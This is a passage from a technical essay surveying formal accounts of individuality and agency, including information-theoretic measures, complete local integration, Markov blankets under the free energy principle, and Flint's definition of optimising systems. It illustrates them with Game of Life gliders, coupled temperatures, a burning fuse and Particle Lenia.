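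Shared information causes trouble in less artificial cases too. Krakauer and colleagues simulate two noisy bits and vary how strongly S depends on its own last value, on E, and on the two in combination. In one set of runs, E keeps its value about 98 per cent of the time. If S in such a world only copied E, its present value would still predict its next one well, because E rarely changes. A\* would be about 0.87 bits, nC only 0.13 and A zero. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a high A\* with a low A and nC as a sign that a system has adapted to its environment. But a thermometer in a room whose temperature changes slowly, or the shadow of a slow animal, would give the same result. A\* alone can't distinguish an organism that has internalised a regularity from an object that merely tracks one.

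### What the measures make of a vortex

Krakauer and colleagues attribute vortices to persistent external conditions, such as temperature gradients in a fluid, and expect nC to identify them. In the 2014 version of their work, they took a high nC to suggest that the researcher had chosen the wrong unit and was looking at a collection of poorly integrated parts. In the 2020 version, they treated it as the mark of a third form of individuality.

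These measures at least give a vortex a different profile from an organism, whereas the definition of a coherent structure isn't meant to distinguish them. But the separation is unlikely to be clean. The current state of a steadily turning vortex also predicts its next state, so its A\* may be high too. Krakauer and colleagues say that distinguishing physical from biological phenomena also requires robustness, meaning that the system has mechanisms that monitor its internal state and correct deviations. None of the formulas includes that requirement.

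### Where does the individual stop?

All these measures assume that the variables have already been divided into S and E. To find the right division, the preprint recommends starting with a small S and adding variables until another one no longer improves how well S predicts its own future. For example, if S describes an animal's movements, adding its metabolism should help, but adding a second animal's limbs should not.

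The mathematics doesn't support this stopping rule. Krakauer and colleagues show that adding variables never lowers A or A\*. For example, two unrelated bits that each copy themselves have an A\* of one bit each, but an A\* of two bits as a pair. By this measure, the pair is a better individual than either bit, and two rocks on opposite sides of the world would be a better individual than one. In the journal version, Krakauer and colleagues accept that the measures cannot fix precise boundaries without a penalty for size, and they leave the search algorithm to future work. Biehl and colleagues instead require the parts of a pattern to depend on one another.

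*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to simulated ecosystems, with groups of species as the candidate individuals. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding any other species makes the prediction worse. This criterion avoids the problem of the two rocks, but A and A\* alone are not enough to apply it, because adding to a group never lowers them.

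Even with a good criterion, there are too many candidates to try. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. For the 100 cells of a 10 × 10 board, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Testing each candidate also takes a great deal of data. A set of 22 cells, the size of Beer's glider, has about 4.2 million possible states, and a table of how often each state follows each other state has about 1.8 × 10¹³ entries. With too few runs to fill such a table, the estimate counts coincidences as information. A single long run may not solve this, because the bit that copies itself never changes within one run, so its A\* there is zero. The same is true of anything perfectly stable, unless the data include runs in which its state is different.

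Researchers can reduce the burden by choosing fewer variables, but this affects the result. In the ecosystem study, the system is a list of population sizes and the environment is the combined population of all the other species. Two very different environments therefore count as the same if their totals match. Krakauer and colleagues say the time step also matters, because the regularities may not show up over very short or very long intervals. They expect a future algorithm to choose the variables and the time scale as it identifies the individual.

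Moving patterns pose a different problem because S is a fixed set of cells. Suppose S is the 22 cells that a glider occupies now and E is the rest of the board. After 20 steps on an empty board, the glider has left all 22 cells, but the measures still describe those cells. Local causal states work better for moving patterns because they label points and let a structure shift from one step to the next, though they need a regular background. We could instead make S travel with the glider by recording the cells around its centre at each step, but we would need to have found the glider already.

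## Can an entity that moves and changes its material be defined, and can it act?

A measure that tracks a fixed set of cells loses a glider once it moves off them. A bacterium is even harder to track because it swims and also replaces its molecules. Biehl and colleagues used their imagined model of the biosphere, in which no variable is labelled "fox", to work out what a definition would have to handle.

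### Three demands from an imagined biosphere

A definition has to let an entity change its material. Suppose the model tracks particles, and we list every particle in a bacterium at noon and follow each one. By evening, the bacterium's metabolism would have replaced many of them, so we would be following particles that had drifted into the water and missing others that the bacterium had taken in.

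The model's variables might instead be the strength of a field at each point in space. Following the same variables would then mean watching one region, which a bacterium can swim out of. So a definition also has to allow for motility.

The remaining demand concerns different runs of the same model. Variables that belong to an organism in one run may belong to nothing alive in another, which Biehl and colleagues call counterfactual variation. If the continents had started in slightly different places, for example, there would presumably still be bacteria, but not in the same places. An animal might also turn left in one run and right in another. Biehl and colleagues admit that nobody can prove this about the real biosphere, because it has only one history. It is easy to see in the Game of Life, because we can start the board with the glider somewhere else or with no glider.

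A set of variables can meet the first two demands if it changes from step to step, and Biehl and colleagues interpret Krakauer and colleagues' proposal in this way. For a glider, the set would contain 22 cells at one step and a slightly different 22 at the next. But Krakauer and colleagues' measures average over all runs, so they give the same sequence of sets for every run. A sequence that follows a glider in one run would pick out empty cells in a run where the glider started elsewhere.

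Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, turns this reasoning into a general rule that a definition of an entity must not exclude anything that some agent is known to do. A rock doesn't have to move to be an entity, but a definition under which no entity could move would be wrong. The rule can eliminate definitions but can't show that one is correct, and it is only as complete as our list of things agents do. Biehl leaves birth, death, growth and replication for later work.

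### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl instead uses spatiotemporal patterns. A spatiotemporal pattern assigns a fixed value to each of a set of variables at chosen places and times. For example, "this cell is on at step three and the cell below it is off at step four" is a pattern of two variables, and it occurs in every run where both values match. A glider's whole life is also one pattern, which covers different cells at different steps and occurs in some runs but not in others. Patterns can therefore meet all three demands.

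They also offer a way to count individuals after a collision, which local causal states left unclear. If two gliders collide and one comes out, the outgoing glider counts as a continuation of one of the others under a long pattern that runs through the collision, and as new under a short pattern that ends there. A criterion could in principle choose between the two patterns.

We need a criterion for which patterns count as entities, because half a glider together with half of a distant block is also a pattern. Biehl uses the term "entity set" for the patterns that a criterion selects. Beer's closed networks could supply such a set if someone stated the conditions for closure formally enough to cover every case.

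### Parts that make one another more likely

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, propose the criterion that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts only a split second, so where there is one half there is nearly always another. An arm makes it much more likely that the rest of a body exists, but hardly affects the chance that a rock does. The same test applies over time, since a living body now makes it more likely that there will be a living body nearby a moment later.

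To measure this for a pattern x, we cut it into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts. That product is what the probability of the whole would be if the parts were independent. Complete local integration is the lowest result over all possible ways of cutting:

ι(x) = min over all cuts of log₂ [ p(x) / product of p(part) ].

The pattern is an entity if ι(x) is greater than zero. Cuts into two or more parts all count. For any cut into n parts, the result is at most (n − 1) log₂ [1 / p(x)], and it reaches this limit only if no part ever occurs without the whole.

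For example, suppose a bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step. The pattern 1,1,1 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. If we cut off the first value, the two parts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.45. Their product is 0.225, and log₂(0.405/0.225) is about 0.85 bits. The pattern 1,0,1 has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

| Cut | 1,1,1 (bits) | 1,0,1 (bits) |
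|---|---|---|
| First value from the other two | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| Last value from the other two | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| Middle value from the two ends | 0.98 | −5.36 |
| All three apart | 1.70 | −4.64 |

Each pattern's score is the lowest figure in its column, so 1,1,1 is an entity with 0.85 bits and 1,0,1 is not. A pattern that changes can still be an entity. If the bit switched its value with probability 0.9 at each step, the two columns would swap, making 1,0,1 the entity. An entity's later stages therefore don't have to resemble its earlier ones, whereas Beer's criterion requires the same organisation to recur.

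The run 1,1,1 also contains other entities. The first two values form one and the last two form another, each with 0.85 bits. The first and last values without the middle one also form an entity, with 0.71 bits. This last entity also occurs in the run 1,0,1, and it is hard to see what sort of thing could exist at the first and third steps but not at the second.

### What the criterion finds

These oddities also appear in the two systems for which Biehl calculated every entity. Both are Markov chains, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Each has two bits followed for three steps, which gives six variables and 203 ways to divide them into groups.

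In the first chain, each bit keeps its starting value forever. Every run contains eight entities with more than one variable, four on each bit, and each entity has a score of exactly one bit. The four on each bit are the same kinds as in the example above, including the one that skips a step. No entity covers both bits, as one would hope, since the bits are independent. Krakauer's measures gave such a pair a higher score than either of its members.

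The second chain adds noise. The pair of bits stays as it is with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01. The entities' scores now range from 0.014 to 0.971 bits. Some entities cover both bits. Others occupy one bit at one step and the other bit at the next, and Biehl takes these as examples of entities that change which variables they occupy, as a moving organism would.

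They show that the definition permits such a change, but they are a poor model of movement. In this chain, neither bit helps predict the other's next value. The two are connected only because a single jump can flip both, and the entities that depend on this connection score less than a tenth as much as those that stay on one bit.

Biehl and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the overlapping entities to the whole run. Suppose we cut an entire run into parts, score the cut as before, and keep it only if every finer version of it has a higher score. Each part of such a cut is then either a single variable or an entity, and every entity in the run is a part of at least one such cut. This theorem provides more support than the soap bubble does. But Biehl and colleagues know of no independent problem to which these entities are the best solution, and they accept that without one the entities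 might be artefacts of their approach.

Tests on a real cellular automaton have been less informative. Biehl and colleagues used a 4 × 4 Game of Life board whose opposite edges join, and looked at steps eight to ten. They calculated only the result of cutting a pattern into single cells at single steps. A positive result is necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to be an entity. The blank board scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring pattern scored 85.4.

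Biehl and colleagues then took a run with a moving shape and searched for the best choice of 14 cells at each step. The best and worst choices, which scored 54.4 and 32.5, both used different cells at different steps. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the best choice shifted too and scored 54.4 again, while the old cells scored only 39.8. The two best scores had to be equal because the board is the same everywhere. They had hoped to find familiar patterns such as the blinker, and they call the results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents.

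### The cost of the probabilities

The calculation soon becomes unmanageable on larger boards. For a 7 × 7 board over three steps, Biehl and colleagues estimate that the most naive method, a table with the probability of every possible run, would take about 10³⁰ petabytes. Because Life is deterministic, going through the 2⁴⁹ starting states, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, would be enough. But even when the probabilities are known, the number of cuts is a problem. There are about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to divide the 22 cells of a glider at a single step, and far more once the pattern covers several steps. Biehl and colleagues could not check whether the glider is an entity by their criterion, and they expect proofs to be more useful than calculation.

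The other difficulty is that the scores depend on how likely each run is, which a faster computer wouldn't change. If the bit in the example starts as 1 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the score of 1,1,1 falls from 0.85 bits to about 0.01, even though the rule is the same. If the bit always starts as 1, the score is zero and the pattern is no longer an entity.

The same happens to every pattern that occurs in Life if the board has only one possible starting state. Whether a glider is an entity therefore depends on boards we never ran and on how the researcher chooses their starting states. Nobody knows how to choose starting states for the biosphere.

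### Acting when the rule fixes everything

An agent also has to act, which usually means making something happen. In a cellular automaton, however, only the rule makes anything happen. Treating an entity as a pattern makes it even harder to say that the entity acts, because the pattern includes everything the entity will ever do and leaves no alternatives open.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, look for the alternatives in other runs. They say an entity acts at a given step if another possible run contains an entity that occupies the same variables at that step and has exactly the same surroundings, but differs at the next step. An observer in the surroundings could not then predict what the entity will do. This is true even if the observer once knew which of the two entities it was facing, because any record of that knowledge would be part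 of the surroundings, which are identical in both runs.

Gliders can meet this definition, provided the entity set includes them. If we turn on the centre cell of the glider in the starting position described earlier and turn off the cell below it, we get another glider. With Beer's margin, both occupy the same 22 cells. On an otherwise empty board, the first glider travels down and to the right, and the second travels up and to the right. Someone who could see only the rest of the board could not tell which way the glider would go.

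Biehl and Polani distinguish value actions, where the two entities occupy the same variables at the next step but with different values, from extent actions, where they occupy different variables. The gliders perform an extent action because they move to different cells.

This is a weak sense of acting. In Biehl's first chain, a bit that never changes performs a value action whenever it keeps its value, because it could have had the other value all along. The definition requires an entity to be unpredictable from outside, but doesn't require it to choose, respond or affect its surroundings.

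### Perception and the usual loop

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the perception-action loop, in which two processes, the agent's memory M and the environment E, influence each other step by step. A perception in this model is a group of environment states that all affect the memory in the same way. If a thermostat turns the heating on at any temperature below 20 degrees, then 12 degrees and 17 degrees are the same perception for it.

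Biehl and Polani extend this idea to patterns. They consider all entities that are identical up to the present step and still exist at the next one. Two states of the surroundings count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for what the entity will be like at the next step. Biehl is fairly sure, but has not proved, that this generalises Beer's classification of what surroundings do to a glider. The definition excludes surroundings that are certain to destroy the entity, so a glider cannot perceive them.

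To recover the loop as a special case, Biehl and Polani choose an entity set that contains every possible history of the agent's memory. These entities all occupy the same variables in every run, so they can perform only value actions. Their perceptions are the usual ones for the memory state the agent is in. Their actions turn out to be equivalent to a property called non-heteronomy. A system is heteronomous if its surroundings determine what it does, and non-heteronomy means that some uncertainty about the agent's next state remains for somebody who knows the present environment:

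H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0.

Bertschinger, one of Krakauer's co-authors, had earlier proposed this quantity with other colleagues as part of a measure of autonomy. It is zero for a thermometer whose next reading depends only on the present temperature, so the thermometer never acts. It is one bit for a fair bit that copies itself and is independent of its environment. The match with the loop is closer for perception than for action, because the loop defines actions by their effect on the environment and non-heteronomy doesn't require such an effect.

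Perception is harder to define when entities overlap. The patterns 1,1 and 1,1,1 start the same way, and both occur in the run 1,1,1. If we add up the probabilities of the entity's possible futures, we count that run twice. Biehl and Polani avoid this by requiring non-interpenetration, which means two different entities with the same past can never occur in the same run. The loop satisfies this condition, but the entities selected by complete local integration do not.

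In the thesis, Biehl avoids the problem by selecting a few mutually exclusive entities. Two different selections gave slightly different probabilities, so an entity's perceptions may depend on which alternatives the researcher chooses. Biehl suggests keeping only the parts of a single cut of the whole run, which can't overlap, but has not worked out which cut to use.

### Chance and the missing goals

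The noisy chain also contains an action that is due purely to chance. The two entities and their surroundings are identical in both runs at one step, but the entities differ at the next. Biehl and Polani had expected a good entity set, or a later definition of goals, to prevent random events from counting as actions, but complete local integration did not prevent this one.

Biehl considers several responses and finds problems with all of them. The definition of action could require the entity's present state to influence its next one, but if that influence has to be stipulated, it is less clear why one should start by finding entities. The criterion for entities might be too weak, although it already tests every possible cut. Or random events might count as a primitive kind of action, and only entities whose actions fit their perceptions in a way that serves a goal would be agents, but neither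 the thesis nor the paper with Polani defines a goal.

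## Does a statistical boundary mark off a thing from its surroundings?

Complete local integration is used to test whether the parts of a pattern belong together. We can also look for a boundary that separates an entity from everything else, such as a bacterium's membrane or the margin of off-cells around Beer's glider. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has made a statistical version of such a boundary the basis of the free energy principle, a general theory of things that persist.

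### The blanket and the four kinds of variable

The coin that Ann and Ben watched is a Markov blanket between their two notes, because the notes are independent once we know how it landed. In general, the variables b are a Markov blanket between the internal variables x and the external variables y if x and y are independent once we know b:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

This is equivalent to saying that the conditional mutual information I(x;y|b) is zero.

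Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for use in networks where no chain of influence leads back to where it started. In such a network, the diagram of influences is enough to find a variable's blanket. The blanket consists of the variables that directly affect the variable, the variables it directly affects, and any other variables that directly affect the ones it affects.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, set out which variables may directly affect which:

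| Kind of variable | What can directly affect it |
|---|---|
| External | External, sensory, active |
| Sensory | External, sensory, active |
| Active | Sensory, active, internal |
| Internal | Sensory, active, internal |

A cell's blanket might be its membrane, but a blanket doesn't have to be a surface in space. Between the visual cortex and an object in view, it might consist of the activity of the retina and the state of the muscles that move the eye.

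According to Ramstead and colleagues, anything that keeps its structure over time must encode a statistical model of its environment. A model has to be distinct from what it models, so they need the blanket to separate the two. If everything directly affected everything else, as in a gas, no single thing could be distinguished from the rest. They say the internal variables encode "beliefs" about the external ones, but by a belief they mean only a probability distribution.

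The free energy in the theory's name measures how good these beliefs are. Let q be the distribution over external variables that the internal variables encode, and let p(y|b) be the correct distribution given the state of the blanket. The free energy is

F = −log p(b) + D(q ‖ p(y|b)),

where D measures how far q is from the correct distribution and is zero only if they match. The first term, called surprisal, is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. A thing that persists spends most of its time in states that are typical of it, so its surprisal is usually low. If its beliefs are also correct, its free energy equals its surprisal, and we can describe it as if it were inferring what lies beyond its boundary.

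Ramstead and colleagues present this as a way to model systems that meet a stipulated definition of a thing, not as a claim about what things really are. Even so, the definition helps find things only if the blankets exist.

### Two variables that never touch

Friston's 2013 argument identified the blanket from the pattern of influences in the table. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine that argument step by step and distinguish two conditions. One is sparse coupling, meaning that internal and external variables don't act on each other directly. The other is that, in the long run, these variables are statistically independent once we know the blanket's state. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other.

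A chain of three variables shows how a system can have the first without the second. Let y be the temperature outdoors, b the temperature of a wall and x the temperature of the room behind it, each measured from its average. Heat passes inwards only, and every temperature tends back to its average while random noise disturbs it:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + y + noise

dx/dt = −x + b + noise.

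The three noises are independent, each with a variance of 2 per unit time. After a while, the variances and covariances stop changing. Setting their rates of change to zero gives them one after another:

var(y) = 1

cov(y,b) = var(y)/2 = 1/2

var(b) = 1 + cov(y,b) = 3/2

cov(y,x) = cov(y,b)/2 = 1/4

cov(b,x) = [cov(y,x) + var(b)]/2 = 7/8.

The outdoor and room temperatures therefore have a covariance of 1/4. For variables like these, whose distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions), the covariance that remains once we know b is

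cov(y,x) − cov(y,b) × cov(b,x) / var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24.

A blanket would make this zero. Only the wall lies between the outdoor air and the room, but conditioning on its present temperature doesn't make them independent, because the room responds to the wall's past. If the wall is at its average temperature on a warm day, it was probably colder earlier, and the room hasn't caught up yet.

The remaining dependence is small. The correlation between y and x falls from 0.18 to −0.04 once we know b, and it would be negligible with couplings of 0.1 instead of 1. The dependence is also purely statistical, because if we held the wall's temperature fixed and heated the air outside, the room would not respond. A boundary defined by interventions can therefore exist where a Markov blanket does not.

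Now let heat pass equally in both directions. Couplings of 1 both ways would make the temperatures grow without limit, so we use 1/2. The covariance between y and x is then 1/2, each has a covariance of 1 with b, and the variance of b is 2. The covariance between y and x given b is therefore 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0, so the blanket is exact.

### How common are exact blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, carry out this kind of analysis for linear systems in general. If the couplings are weak enough that their squares and products can be ignored, sparse coupling gives a blanket. When those terms are included, a dependence between the inside and the outside appears wherever one boundary variable drives both, because both then carry traces of its past. This dependence cancels out only for particular combinations of couplings.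 Systems in which influence runs one way round a loop come closer to having a blanket while the couplings are weak. Perfectly symmetric coupling gives a blanket at any strength that keeps the system stable.

Aguilera and colleagues doubt that organisms have this symmetry. An organism's exchanges with its surroundings are asymmetric, and some of these asymmetries maintain the difference between inside and outside. Living things also stay far from equilibrium, whereas a system with fully symmetric coupling and equal noise is at equilibrium, meaning that its statistics would be the same if we played a recording of it backwards.

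Later versions of Friston's argument add conditions meant to ensure that the blanket exists. Biehl and colleagues show that, in the systems they analyse, one such set of conditions prevents the sensory variables from directly influencing the internal ones and the active variables from directly influencing the external ones. It is then doubtful whether these variables should be called "sensory" and "active".

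Linear systems are a narrow test, and Friston had replied that linear dynamics describe living systems poorly. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues therefore tested two nonlinear systems, each with six variables, in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). The first joins two copies of the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations. Friston and co-workers had found a blanket in this joined system after replacing its true distribution with a Gaussian one. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the true distribution from ten million runs with random starting points, and found that the inside and outside still shared information once the state of the boundary was known. When the two copies were disconnected, the inside and outside shared almost none.

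The second system has six elements that are each on or off and influence one another at random. With equal couplings, it is at equilibrium and has an exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues tried 10,000 sets of unequal couplings at each setting. The further a system was from equilibrium, the more information its inside and outside tended to share once the boundary was known. Both examples are tiny, however, and defenders of the principle have suggested that blankets need many dimensions, which Aguilera and colleagues call "a speculation".

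Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, give the argument for it. They accept that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derive what else it takes when the steady state is Gaussian. Their condition depends on how the system moves. Part of the motion carries it towards more probable states and balances the noise. The rest circulates among equally probable states, like water going round a basin. If this circulation doesn't connect the internal and active variables with the external and sensory ones, a linear system has a blanket exactly when

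(circulation between external and sensory) × (dependence between sensory and internal) = 0.

With many sensory variables, this product becomes a sum of products, one for each variable. Heins and Da Costa argue that in a large system with mostly local interactions, nearly all the factors are zero, so two non-zero factors will rarely fall in the same product. For example, if two lists of ten numbers each have five non-zero entries in random places, the chance that no non-zero entries line up is 1 in 252. If the lists have a thousand numbers and still only five non-zero entries each, the chance is about 97.5 per cent.

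The weak point is the assumption that the places are random. A receptor in a cell's membrane connects the outside with the inside, so it is likely to have a non-zero entry in both lists. The sum must also be zero for every pairing of an internal variable with an external one. Heins and Da Costa say that whether real systems are sparse in the required way depends on prior assumptions about them, and they leave testing this to future work.

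### When nearly everything has a blanket

In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead considers the matter largely settled. He is replying to critics who argue that the free energy principle doesn't apply to some interesting systems because they have no blankets. Ramstead accepts their reasoning but denies that these systems lack blankets. He relies on a proof by the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel, which uses a "blanket index" to measure how far a system is from having an exact blanket. The index tends to zero as systems grow, so large sparse systems nearly always have at least an approximate blanket.

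Ramstead and colleagues conclude that essentially all physical systems have blankets, and point out that even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules. They describe the systems in Aguilera's linear analysis as low-dimensional edge cases. The proof weakens the objection from small examples, but it concerns systems whose steady state is at least approximately Gaussian, and it doesn't show that the blanket of a large system lies where a biologist would draw the boundary.

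If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one can't distinguish a thing from an arbitrary region. Beck and Ramstead (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, noting that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. In a cellular automaton like rule 54, for example, the blanket of one cell at one step has ten members: the three cells at the previous step that determine its state, the three at the next step that depend on it, and the four others at the same step that those three also depend on. This follows from the neighbourhoods alone, so it is true of every cell in every run, including cells in the middle of a blank row.

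Some earlier work reduced the number of candidates by requiring the blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. Beck and Ramstead find this requirement both too strict and too lenient. It excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the flame burns different fuel at each moment, but it admits any stretch of the fuse, whether or not it is burning.

### Letting the boundary move

Beck and Ramstead make two changes. First, they look for blankets in whole histories instead of in the steady state, where they agree that sparse coupling usually doesn't produce one. In the one-way chain, anyone who knows the wall's entire history knows everything that has affected the room apart from the room's own noise. The outdoor temperature then adds no information about the room, and the −1/24 disappears.

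This works only if each boundary variable takes direct input from only one side, as Friston's sensory and active variables do. In the symmetric example, the wall takes heat from both sides. If the wall warms quickly, the room or the outside air is probably warm, so a cold room would suggest that the outside air is very warm. That system has an exact blanket at each moment but none for histories.

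The second change is to let the blanket move, which vastly increases the number of candidates. Among these, Beck and Ramstead choose the division into objects that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, which also depends on finding a shorter description, but here the description must divide the system into insides, boundaries and an environment.

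The algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements, such as the positions of particles or the temperatures at points along a fuse. At every moment, each element is labelled as part of the environment, the boundary of a particular object, or the inside of that object. With N objects, there are 2N + 1 labels. Each label has a few large-scale variables that summarise the behaviour of all its elements, and an element's measurements depend only on the variables for its current label.

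This model builds in the blanket by fixing two sets of terms at zero. One set stops the large-scale variables for an object's inside and those for the environment from influencing each other directly. The other stops an element's label from changing between "inside" and "environment" without first becoming "boundary". A food molecule entering a cell, for example, would have to count as part of the membrane on its way in. Because labels can change, an object can move or replace its material, two of the things that Biehl and colleagues said a definition must allow.

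To fit the model, the program repeats three steps:

1. Given its current estimate of the large-scale variables, it calculates how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
2. Given those labels, it estimates the history of the large-scale variables again.
3. Given both, it adjusts the model's parameters, such as how strongly the variables influence one another and how often labels change.

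Beck and Ramstead trained their model at least ten times for each system, with 50 rounds each time, and kept the result with the highest score. The score rises with how well a model accounts for the data and falls with unnecessary complexity.

### A cradle, a fuse, an attractor and a cell

The first test was a simulation of Newton's cradle, in which five balls hang in a row and a ball swinging in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. A method for finding a fixed blanket identified one object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm usually labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the rest as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly gained speed in a collision, so it was empty for most of the run. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment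 on the other.

Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle in both ways, as a single pendulum or as two groups of balls. This is a fair defence of the labels as descriptions, but it leaves two incompatible answers to what the object is. If it is a single pendulum, the same object is made of a ball on the left at one moment and a ball on the right at the next.

The fuse gave a clearer result. The program received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along a simulated fuse, over 800 time steps and 200 runs. The best solution labelled the flame as the object, its leading and trailing edges as the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. In one run, the flame went out partway through, and the object label disappeared too. The algorithm can therefore follow an entity through a complete change of material and mark when it ends. Some attempts instead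 labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored lower.

The third system was a single Lorenz system, whose state circles one of two regions for a while and then crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled one region "object", the other "environment" and the crossing between them "boundary". Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase. The system had only one element to label, the moving point itself, so the labels could divide the run into periods but not the system into a thing and its surroundings.

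The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulated world of particles that attract or repel one another depending on their distance. From a random start, the particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five:

- the initial disorder
- a simple membrane
- a complex membrane
- a disordered nucleus
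- a tight nucleus.

Several of these are stages of the same part. When the membrane grew its arms, it was labelled as a different object, so anyone counting individuals by their labels would record one individual ending and another beginning where a biologist would see growth. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching from one object to another. None of the five objects was the cell as a whole. The labels seem to identify kinds of behaviour more reliably than individuals.

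### What the algorithm needs to be told

The researcher has to set a maximum number of objects, but the algorithm can use fewer. In Particle Lenia, it left six of the 11 unused. The limit still matters in a small model. With one object allowed, the program can only divide the cradle into an object, its boundary and everything else.

Two of the model's assumptions also limit its use for prediction. Beck and Ramstead assume that the large-scale variables influence one another linearly, so the program treats nonlinear behaviour as noise. They also assume that the labels change independently of what the objects are doing, although in their general theory the changes depend on the boundary. Without new data, the labels soon drift towards being equally likely. Beck and Ramstead warn that, for both reasons, this version can't be relied on for prediction. This is a serious limitation because the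 method justifies its labels by their predictive value. They plan to remove it with a nonlinear model.

Someone also has to decide what to measure and what counts as an element. For the fuse, the program received exactly the three quantities in which a flame stands out. It could not have found the flame from the positions of the fuel particles alone. Beck and Ramstead also relied on human intuition to judge the labels, as Rupe and colleagues did with vortices, and had no independent record of the correct boundaries.

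Beck and Ramstead don't think the objects have any special metaphysical status. They start from the observer, for whom a good label makes future measurements less surprising, whereas much of the literature on the free energy principle starts from the idea that things minimise surprise. On their view, both solutions for the cradle can be useful, and there is no further answer about which is the real object. But a biologist who wants to know how many cells have died needs more than a useful label.

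### Objects with policies

Beck and Ramstead connect their objects with agents through the policy, which in reinforcement learning is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. If we know how an object's sensory and active variables behave together over time, we can calculate how its outputs depend on its past inputs, and this dependence is its policy. Two objects with the same boundary behaviour therefore have the same policy, whatever is inside them. But a flame also has a policy in this sense, and so does the environment, because the equations treat both sides of the boundary alike.

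The claim that internal variables carry beliefs about external ones doesn't separate agents from other objects either. Friston's account needs a rule that converts the most likely internal state, for each state of the blanket, into the most likely external state. The one-way chain of temperatures has such a rule, even though it has no steady-state blanket and the room only warms up and cools down. Given b, the most likely room temperature is 7b/12 and the most likely outdoor temperature is b/3, so multiplying the first by 4/7 gives the second. Aguilera and colleagues point out that, more generally, such a rule can exist in linear systems with or without a blanket.

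They also question whether describing a system as inferring its surroundings lets us predict what it will do. The mathematics links free energy to the average direction of change for a given state of the blanket, but the system's path can differ from this average. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average points away from it.

Ramstead and colleagues reply that systems like these are uninteresting because their most likely external state has no dynamics of its own to follow. They distinguish them from systems that track a changing environment. The distinction is useful, but a thermometer also tracks a changing environment. In the burning fuse, the environment even tracked the flame, rather than the reverse. The environment's variable followed the flame's position, while the flame's internal variable mostly reflected the heat it released.

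Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds objects, but its score does not depend on whether an object acts to preserve itself. It can show when a flame went out, but to treat the flame as an agent, we would also need to know whether it could have behaved differently and whether its behaviour made it more likely to keep burning.

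## When can a persistent entity be described as having goals?

Asking whether a flame's behaviour helps to keep it burning is, in a very minimal sense, asking whether the flame has a goal. The simplest proposals for answering such questions are based only on where a system ends up after it is disturbed, with no reference to beliefs or minds.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it, even if we push it on the way down. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudge moves it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

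Another of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly changes x a little in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites x while the program runs, the next steps correct the error. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. With the step size in Flint's code, overwriting x with −1 makes it converge to −√2, and overwriting it with 100 makes each correction overshoot further than the last.

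Flint uses "robustness" to mean how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. If we build a wall across the valley, a ball moved only by gravity gets stuck behind it, but a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The ball with the robot is therefore a stronger optimising system than the ball without it, though the difference is only in degree.

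Flint applies the definition to the whole system of ball, valley and robot, without first separating an agent from the thing it works on. The definition can therefore be used where nobody has drawn a boundary, but it assigns the target to the whole system and not yet to any entity within it. Flint also considers duality, the extent to which we can tell the part that optimises from the part it works on, and retargetability, which is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no change that small will make a ball roll somewhere else. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, yet no single part does the optimising. To give it a different shape of leaf, we would have to change the genes in all its cells.

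### Optimising for emptiness

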